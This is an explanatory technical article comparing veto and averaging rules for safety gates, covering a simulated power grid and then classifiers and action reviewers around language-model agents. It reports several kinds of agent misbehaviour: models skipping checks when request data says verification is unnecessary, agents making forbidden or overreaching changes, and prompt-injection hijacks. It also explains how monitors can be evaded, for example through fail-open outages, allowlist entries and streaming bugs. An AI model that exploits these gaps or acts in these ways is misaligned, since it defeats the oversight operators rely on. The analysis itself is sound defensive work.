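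A stricter gate would have an unfair advantage in this comparison, so Xia used half of the cases to adjust each gate until it refused about 10% of safe requests. For the veto gate, this meant allowing a reading to go slightly over the limit. On the other half of the cases, the blending gate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests under attack, and the veto gate approved 8.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 17.6 to 29.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gates refused 15% to 18% of safe requests in this half, more than planned, but their rates did not differ significantly.

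A hypothetical request shows how the two uses of a reading lead to different decisions. Suppose the real voltage at a meter is 104.2%, the false reports have lowered the estimate to 103.3%, and the new caps would raise the voltage by 1.5 points.

| Gate | Starting voltage | After the rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 103.3% | 104.8% | Approve |
| Blend | 103.44% | 104.94% | Approve |
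| Veto | 104.2% | 105.7% | Refuse |

The blended figure assumes that the four readings undo 16% of the false shift, which was the median in Xia's test. The correction is small because the false reports are more numerous and agree with each other, and the estimator weights each measurement by its expected accuracy, which is about the same for the solar plants' voltage reports as for the meters. A plain average of four correct readings and 21 that were all wrong by the same amount would also undo 16% of the error, since 4 is 16% of 25.

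Weighting by accuracy is right when errors are independent, because random errors tend to cancel. Here, one attacker chose all the false reports, but the estimator treats them as independent evidence. This is the same mistake as counting two mechanics' opinions separately when both relied on the same faulty gauge.

The blending gate approved about 27% of unsafe requests however strict its limit was. Its search for bad data flagged most of the attacks but missed those that hid the dangerous voltage deeply enough. Even with 16 meters, it approved 15%, about the same share as the veto gate approved with one meter.

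### When blending works nearly as well, or better

The blending gate did badly mostly because it gave the solar reports too much weight. Xia also tried an estimator that multiplied the assumed variance of these reports by 256, which means expecting errors 16 times as large. The gate using it approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% for the veto, a difference that could be due to chance. A compensatory rule can therefore protect almost as well as a veto if it gives less weight to data an attacker could falsify.

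But the designer has to know which source to distrust before choosing those weights. The veto gate also needs someone to decide which meters to trust, but it doesn't need a tuned weight or a new estimate for every request. An engineer can verify its decision by adding two numbers for each meter.

More accurate meters also narrow the gap, because the estimator gives them more weight. When each meter's constant error was typically 0.1% instead of 0.3%, both gates approved fewer than 1% of unsafe requests. At 0.5%, the blend approved 66% of them and the veto 25%.

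Blending worked better than the veto gate for some faults. When the attacker controlled only the plants making the request, the estimator with reduced weights approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the veto gate, because the other plants' true reports could help correct the false ones. The ordinary blend also did better, by 5.8 points, when the operator's records wrongly showed that a plant's automatic voltage control was switched on. A veto based on four meters doesn't use data from the rest of the network that could help detect such errors.

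Each extra meter that can veto a request also adds a chance that a measurement error will stop a safe one. The next table shows this for the gate that includes the trial, without the adjustment to 10% false refusals.

| Meters read | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Xia recommends allowing each reading a small tolerance when the gate uses many meters. More accurate meters would reduce both false refusals and false approvals. Cutting the meters' typical constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered the four-meter veto's false refusals from 36% to 9% and its false approvals under attack from 4.0% to 1.4%.

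### Attacks designed for the veto gate

The attacks so far targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker choose the best of 18 attacks against each gate. The attacker knew the gate's settings and which meters it would read, but not what those meters would show. The test used 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

The veto gate still took the predicted rise from the twin, and one of these attacks exploited this. Suppose a plant can produce 100 kilowatts, the operator has capped it at 20, and it requests 60 more. If it falsely reports that it already produces 95, the twin adds 60, limits the total to the plant's maximum of 100, and predicts the effect of only 5 extra kilowatts. The meter readings are correct, but the gate adds far too small a rise to them. With this attack available, the veto gate approved 87% of unsafe requests even with the trial step, and both blending gates approved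 98%.

The remedy was to calculate the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker can't change. This made almost no difference to predictions when nobody was attacking.

| Gate, after the remedy | Unsafe requests approved under the attack chosen for it |
|---|---|
| Blend | 78% |
| Blend with less weight on the solar reports | 36% |
| Veto with trial | 20% |

The veto gate had approved 11% of the same requests when the attack was aimed at the ordinary gate, so an attacker who studied the veto gate nearly doubled its failures. The remaining attacks worked by distorting the predicted rise by smaller amounts, and most of the resulting violations were slight. The veto gate approved 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a point, while the ordinary blend approved 43%.

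The 3.1% applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the meters, and a real attacker might eventually learn of them. The 20% covers only the 18 attacks Xia tried, on one simulated network, so it isn't an upper limit either.

### Mistakes in the operator's records

The agent and the gate can rely on the same false information even without an attacker. Local networks distribute power over three live wires, called *phases*, and a small solar plant may connect to just one. If the records list the wrong phase, the twin predicts the rise on the wrong wire. The meters don't fully solve this, because the operator uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is on.

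With such an error in the records, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The meter vetoes reduced this to 28%, the trial alone to 21%, and the two together to 12%. If the two checks had missed cases independently, about 14% would have passed both, so their misses seem to have overlapped little. The trial measures what the network actually does, so it doesn't depend on the twin being right, but small trials often produced a change too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

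The solar plants' reports are true in these cases, and asking the plants for new readings worked almost as well as using the meters. With the wrong phase in the records, the gate that gave those readings a veto approved 29% of unsafe requests, compared with 28% for the gate that used the meters. A source can therefore be good independent evidence against a clerical error even if it is useless against someone who has taken control of it.

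Large errors had the opposite effect. When the records showed the wrong switch positions, the search for bad data stopped every request, safe or unsafe, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records.

### Language models with and without a mandatory checker

In the experiments above, every gate judged the same prepared requests. Xia also put three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in charge of the decision. The models could consult the estimate and the twin, read up to 12 meters and run a trial. They could then approve all or part of a request, reject it or pass it to a person.

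None of the models' decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the limit, even with no gate in place. A simple program that relied on the false estimate approved every such request. Xia had expected the models to fail as the ordinary gate had, because they received the same estimate. The models read the meters in at least 89% of cases, found that the voltages were higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request.

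However, nothing forced them to do this. When the request data included a note that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the plants making the request rather than where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Applying the veto gate to the models' decisions stopped all three violations. Across all conditions, the gate prevented seven violations and caused none.

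Written instructions were a weak alternative to the gate. When the records listed the wrong phase, the three models together caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests without instructions and seven with the checking procedure in their prompt. These counts are too small to show that the instructions did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. A program that followed the written procedure exactly failed in 6 of 23 cases, because rules short enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

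The models also released less power than the gate would have allowed. In safe cases without an attack, they released 68% to 76% of the power requested, mostly by approving requests in part. With the veto gate checking its decisions, the program that relied on the estimate released 96%, but it caused a few more violations than the models did under the same gate.

A further experiment tested the effect of the checker's quality separately from the effect of having to use it. Haiku and Sonnet could call the veto gate, including its trial, as a tool. The grid carried out whatever the model decided in the voluntary version, but in the mandatory version it carried out an approval only if the checker had accepted exactly the same caps. The next table also includes a simple program that never called the checker. Violations are out of 164 unsafe requests, and power released is a share of the power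 sought in safe requests.

| Who decides | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory | Power released, voluntary | Power released, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 | 12 | 77% | 72% |
| Sonnet | 11 | 14 | 81% | 79% |
| Program that never checks | 72 | 0 | 97% | 0% |

Making the checker mandatory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. The requirement changed little because, when the checker was optional, Haiku already used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Every violation followed an approval that the checker had accepted, except for one trial that itself exceeded the limit by 0.01%. Nearly all of the violations that followed an accepted approval happened when the records listed the wrong phase. The checker accepted only 1 of 119 unsafe settings after a trial with half of the requested power, but 44 of 135 after a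 trial with a quarter of it.

For these two models, a larger trial would probably prevent more violations than stricter enforcement, although it would also bring the real network closer to its limit during the test. Enforcement matters when an agent skips the check. In the last row, it stopped all 72 violations by a program that never checked, but it also blocked every safe request, since that program never obtained an approval. An operator who can't be sure that an agent will keep checking has reason to make the check mandatory, even if it usually changes nothing. Xia tested only Claude models, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to how the models checked, so the high rate of voluntary use may not hold for other agents or against an attacker who tries harder to persuade them to skip the check.

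## Filters and approval checks around deployed language models

A public chatbot or coding agent usually has several layers of checks. An *input classifier* estimates whether each request is for something dangerous. An *output classifier* estimates whether the answer contains something dangerous, often while the model is still writing it. If the model can use tools, fixed rules may forbid certain commands, and a second model may review each action before it runs.

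The gate on the electricity grid could read four meters for every request, but a public chatbot handles far more requests, nearly all of them harmless, and running the most accurate classifier on every one would take a lot of compute. Developers therefore often build a *cascade*, in which a first stage that uses little compute examines everything and passes only what it flags to a slower second stage.

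### The arithmetic of a cascade

The second stage of a cascade can clear whatever the first has flagged, so the cascade blocks a request only when both stages flag it. Plant engineers would call this 2oo2 (two out of two), because both channels must signal for a trip to occur.

Suppose the first stage catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 10% of safe ones. The second stage would catch 90% and flag 5% if it examined everything. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful requests (0.95 × 0.90) and refuses 0.5% of safe ones (0.10 × 0.05).

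If each stage has a veto, a harmful request gets through only when both stages miss it. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.10, so the gate catches 99.5% of harmful requests. A safe request has to pass both stages, with probability 0.90 × 0.95, so the gate refuses 14.5% of safe requests.

| Rule | Harm caught, independent errors | Safe requests refused | Harm caught, full overlap | Safe requests refused |
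|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 85.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 5% |
| Each stage has a veto | 99.5% | 14.5% | 95% | 10% |

In the last two columns, the first stage also flags everything that the second stage flags. The cascade therefore performs exactly like the second stage alone and refuses ten times as many safe requests as it would if the stages' errors were independent. A cascade keeps false refusals low only if its stages mistakenly flag different safe requests.

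The better rule also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the checks make independent errors. Out of every 100,000 requests, the cascade lets through about 15 of the 100 harmful ones and refuses 500 safe ones. Two vetoes let through at most one harmful request but refuse about 14,500 safe ones. That is roughly 1,000 extra refusals for each extra harmful request stopped, so the vetoes are better only if a false approval does more than 1,000 times the harm of a false refusal.

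A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage misses, so designers usually make that stage overcautious. If the first stage caught 99% of harm and flagged 30% of safe requests, the cascade would catch 89.1% of harm and refuse 1.5% of safe requests. The second stage would have to examine about three times as many requests.

### Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built against *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to turn it into training examples. An input classifier and an output classifier could each block an exchange. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the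 classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

The output classifier gives a new score after every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and stops the answer as soon as one score is too high. A long answer therefore has many chances to set off a false alarm. The software also has to stop the answer quickly once the classifier flags it. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from faulty software that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

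Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four arrangements. An *exchange classifier* evaluates the answer together with the request. A cascade puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. In the newest version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute, and it smooths its score over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer.

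| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious failures found by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output classifier | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a weighted score | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The compute savings are large, but the evidence that the newest system is safer than the plain cascade is weak. At the cascade's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two failures, so finding one is unsurprising. The testers also had different reward schemes and attacked different Claude models.

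The newest system isn't a pure cascade. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Each score is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the system refuses when the weighted total is above zero (the real threshold isn't public). If the probe returns 3 (a 95% chance of harm) and the classifier returns −3 (a 5% chance), the total is 0.30 and the system refuses. An ordinary cascade would have allowed the exchange because of the classifier's low score. If the probe returns only 1 and the classifier still returns −3, the total is −0.80 and the system allows the exchange.

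This is a compensatory rule, and there is a good case for one here, because both checks estimate whether the same exchange is harmful and they seem to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The system refuses about one in 110 of the exchanges it escalates. But the probe can still let an exchange through by itself, since the 94.5% of traffic that isn't escalated never reaches the classifier.

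Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two tiers, but they give no error rates. As they describe it, the first tier decides only whether the content relates to biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then examines any content that does. Every harmless biology question therefore reaches the second tier, while a dangerous one that the first tier misclassifies as another subject gets no further check.

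### Reviewing a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a classifier reviews the commands instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the classifier as a two-stage cascade. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is told to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

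The system applies fixed rules before the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, much like deny-overrides rules in computer networks. Reading files and editing within the project mostly need no review, and the classifier checks nearly everything else.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Overreaching actions allowed, of 52 | Simulated data thefts allowed, of 1,000 |
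|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overreaching actions came from real sessions in which the agent tried to do more than the user wanted. The second stage cut false refusals by a factor of 21, but it also approved about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the whole cascade could be from about 9% to 30%.

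These figures don't show whether the stages err independently, because Anthropic did not publish the second stage's verdicts on actions the first allowed. Both stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, so they probably share many mistakes.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up a piece of work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Weak evidence of consent can therefore outweigh clear evidence of danger within a single check.

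The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. The developers had already excluded the agent's explanations and the results its tools return, which could falsely reassure the classifier. As a result, the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a command, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions.

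Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a further safeguard called hard denies. The classifier is supposed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The system is therefore a hybrid in which the user's consent can permit some dangerous actions but not others.

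The same announcement reports a test of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An outside company made 720 attempts to hijack each model with instructions hidden in material it would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, a similar mode, and 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

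The test provides little evidence about Anthropic's own gate, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models even without auto mode. It also does not establish which product is safer, because Anthropic commissioned the test and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

### An average with a veto for critical findings

Nio, a tool that screens AI agents' actions, averages risk scores but doesn't rely on the average alone. Nio's *How a final score becomes a verdict* lists five scoring checks. Three have a weight of 1, and the other two have a weight of 2 because they tend to be more accurate. At the default setting, Nio allows an action with an average below 0.5, asks the user to confirm from 0.5 up to 0.8, and refuses above that. If any check reports a critical finding, Nio refuses at once.

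In the documentation's example, the scores are 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.60, and the third and fifth count double:

(0.35 + 0.42 + 2 × 0.55 + 0.48 + 2 × 0.60) ÷ 7 = 0.507

Nio asks the user to confirm. No single score is alarming, so this is a case where adding up small doubts helps.

The average alone would be a poor defence against a single serious danger. In another of the documentation's examples, a check with a weight of 1 gives a score of 0.92 to a command that downloads and runs unknown code. If the other four checks returned zero, the average would be 0.13 and the action would go ahead. The threshold is far too high for any check to have a veto under the condition for weighted sums worked out earlier. The rule for critical findings provides one, but only if the check labels the finding correctly.

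Nio averages scores from only the checks that ran. Without the fifth check, the example's score falls from 0.507 to 0.47, and Nio allows the action without asking. An outage could have the same effect if Nio treats a check that times out as one that didn't run. An entry on the user's list of approved commands can also end the evaluation before any scoring, so a careless entry can bypass the veto.

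### Gates that log, retry or block

A gate may detect a problem and still let the action proceed. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested three versions of a gate on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. Before the agent changed a customer record, a second model checked the evidence for the change. Each version handled an objection differently:

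- The first logged the objection and made the change anyway.
- The second sent the objection back to the agent for up to two more attempts, then made the change even if the checker still objected.
- The third allowed the same attempts, then blocked the change and ended the conversation.

Only the third version is a full gate, because the first fails open by design and the second fails open whenever the agent can't satisfy the checker.

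Without a gate, the agents made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the airline's policy protected, in 11.1% of 540 conversations. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop. None of the gates reduced the rate significantly. With the blocking gate, one of the two agent models made fewer forbidden changes for the airline, and the other more often failed to make changes it should have made for the shop, but either difference could be due to chance.

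Im traced two failures at the shop to the evidence the checker received. To save space, the software cut each message to 800 characters and sometimes dropped older ones. In one conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950, so it was cut off, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times. In the other, the checker's input omitted the fact that the customer had proved their identity. A longer excerpt would have helped more than a different combining rule. The checker could also have returned "unknown" and fetched the missing fact, as Zabolotnii's rule would require.

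The study also shows that a reviewer can become stricter without getting better at telling correct conversations from faulty ones. Im asked language models to judge 120 finished conversations that two people had already assessed. Eleven contained a forbidden change, and 55 were correct in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, caught 5 of the 11 and wrongly failed 11 of the 55. Giving it the company's policy as well had much the same effect as tightening a threshold, since it then caught all 11 but wrongly failed 40 of the 55.

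A simple rule compared whether a change had occurred with whether the task called for one. It caught all 11 and wrongly failed only 2 of the 55. But someone had to specify in advance which tasks called for a change, and the rule couldn't check whether an expected change was the right one.

### Separate roles for proposing and approving

Accountants have long required one person to propose a payment and another to approve it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) applied this principle to an AI agent with access to a computer's files. One component drafts an action, a policy gate judges it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. The final version adds a *sandbox*, a part of the operating system that limits which files a program can change.

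Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 117 disguised attacks that could actually run.

| Arrangement | Dangerous operations approved | Disguised attacks approved | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 31.1% | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 29.7% | 30.8% | 0% |
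| All four roles and the sandbox | 23.0% | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox acts as a second veto. It stopped most of the disguised attacks that the gate had approved, but it also caused every false refusal. The gate permitted work in a temporary folder where the sandbox forbade changes, so the sandbox refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks after the gate had approved them. These refusals protected nothing the policy meant to protect, and giving both checks the same list of folders should remove most of them. The first count was 11 false refusals out of 54 (20.4%), but five of those came from an error in the simulated sandbox, which treated reading a file as changing it.

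The 23.0% approval rate for dangerous operations is probably an overestimate for a system with an attentive human. Jing counted every request for human approval as approved, assuming that the agent might approve its own request. In the actual design, a person has to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.

The 7.7% also depends on the simulated sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks on the real one, five (7.6%) had an effect, but the simulation had not predicted an effect for any of those five. The close match between the two rates is therefore a coincidence.

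### When a check gives no answer

Designers of these systems handle outages and unanswered questions in different ways. Rapidflare's *How We Built a 100% Effective Multi-Layer Safety Filter* describes a filter for chatbots that answer questions about electronic products. svault-ai, a small open-source tool, gives passwords and keys to AI agents after an AI judge reviews the request.

| System | What is missing | What happens |
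|---|---|---|
| Rapidflare | The filter's verdict | The question goes through |
| svault-ai, medium-sensitivity secret | The judge's verdict | The tool releases the secret and flags the event |
| svault-ai, high-sensitivity secret | The judge's verdict | The tool refuses |
| Claude Code | The classifier's verdict | The action usually doesn't run, and the agent may try again |
| Jing's gate | A person's answer | The request expires as a refusal |
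| Nio, default setting | Any way to ask the user | The action runs, and Nio logs a warning |

Rapidflare argues that a technical fault should never stop legitimate users from getting answers, and that later stages limit the chatbot to the customer's products anyway. This is reasonable for a chatbot that can only answer questions, because a bad answer is embarrassing but rarely dangerous. The same rule would be a poor one for an agent that can delete files, because anyone able to overload the check could switch it off. Nio's default is harder to defend, since the missing answer concerns an action that already scored high enough to need confirmation.

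Svault-ai's approach of deciding by the stakes seems the best of these, but someone has to classify each secret correctly beforehand. A flag also can't undo the release of a password.

Claude Code treats a missing verdict differently from an objection. When the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict, the agent learns whether a retry might help, and auto mode stops the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. If the user's own copy of Claude Code sends the request and the conversation is too long for the classifier, that copy asks the user instead, if someone is there to answer. Anthropic accepts more risk for a helper agent's finished report, which only passes on information. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note advising it to verify the work.

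Failing closed can also hide faults. One of the bugs that Jing found made the gate deny every request of two kinds. This looked like strictness, and the overall results didn't reveal the bug. A gate should therefore log whether it denied a request because a check malfunctioned or because the check found a problem with the request.

### The cost of refusals to users and reviewers

Even a low rate of false refusals adds up in a long session. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 200 of them has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. At a rate of 8.5%, the agent would face about 17 wrong refusals. Anthropic's auto mode makes each one less disruptive by letting the agent look for a safer way to do the task instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user takes over approvals. When no user is present,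 the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

When Claude Code refuses an action, it normally tells the agent which rule it broke, and Zheng and colleagues found that specific reasons prevented pointless retries. svault-ai returns the same vague message for every refusal so that an agent can't learn what to change to get the secret. Specific messages suit an agent that makes honest mistakes, and vague ones an agent that may be working for an attacker.

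Delay is easier to limit. Claude Code skips the classifier for routine edits, and Rapidflare runs its check, which takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, while the chatbot starts up.

Sending every doubtful action to a person works poorly when there are too many to review carefully. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that people also stop reading. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

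The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the counts show what would happen if the person and the classifier worked together:

| Who can block | Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 |
| The classifier alone | 937 |
| Either one | 943 |
| Only both together | 137 |

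Adding the person's veto would have stopped just six more commands. Letting the person clear whatever the classifier flagged, as in a cascade, would have removed most of the protection. People might pay more attention if they saw only a few flagged commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to read requests that are infrequent and important.

Users can also turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If the two-veto gate in the first example caught 99.5% of harm but a quarter of sessions ran without it, it would catch only about 75% overall, assuming harm was equally common in those sessions. If everyone left the cascade on, it would catch 85.5%, which is more than the two-veto gate would catch if users turned that gate off in more than about 14% of sessions.
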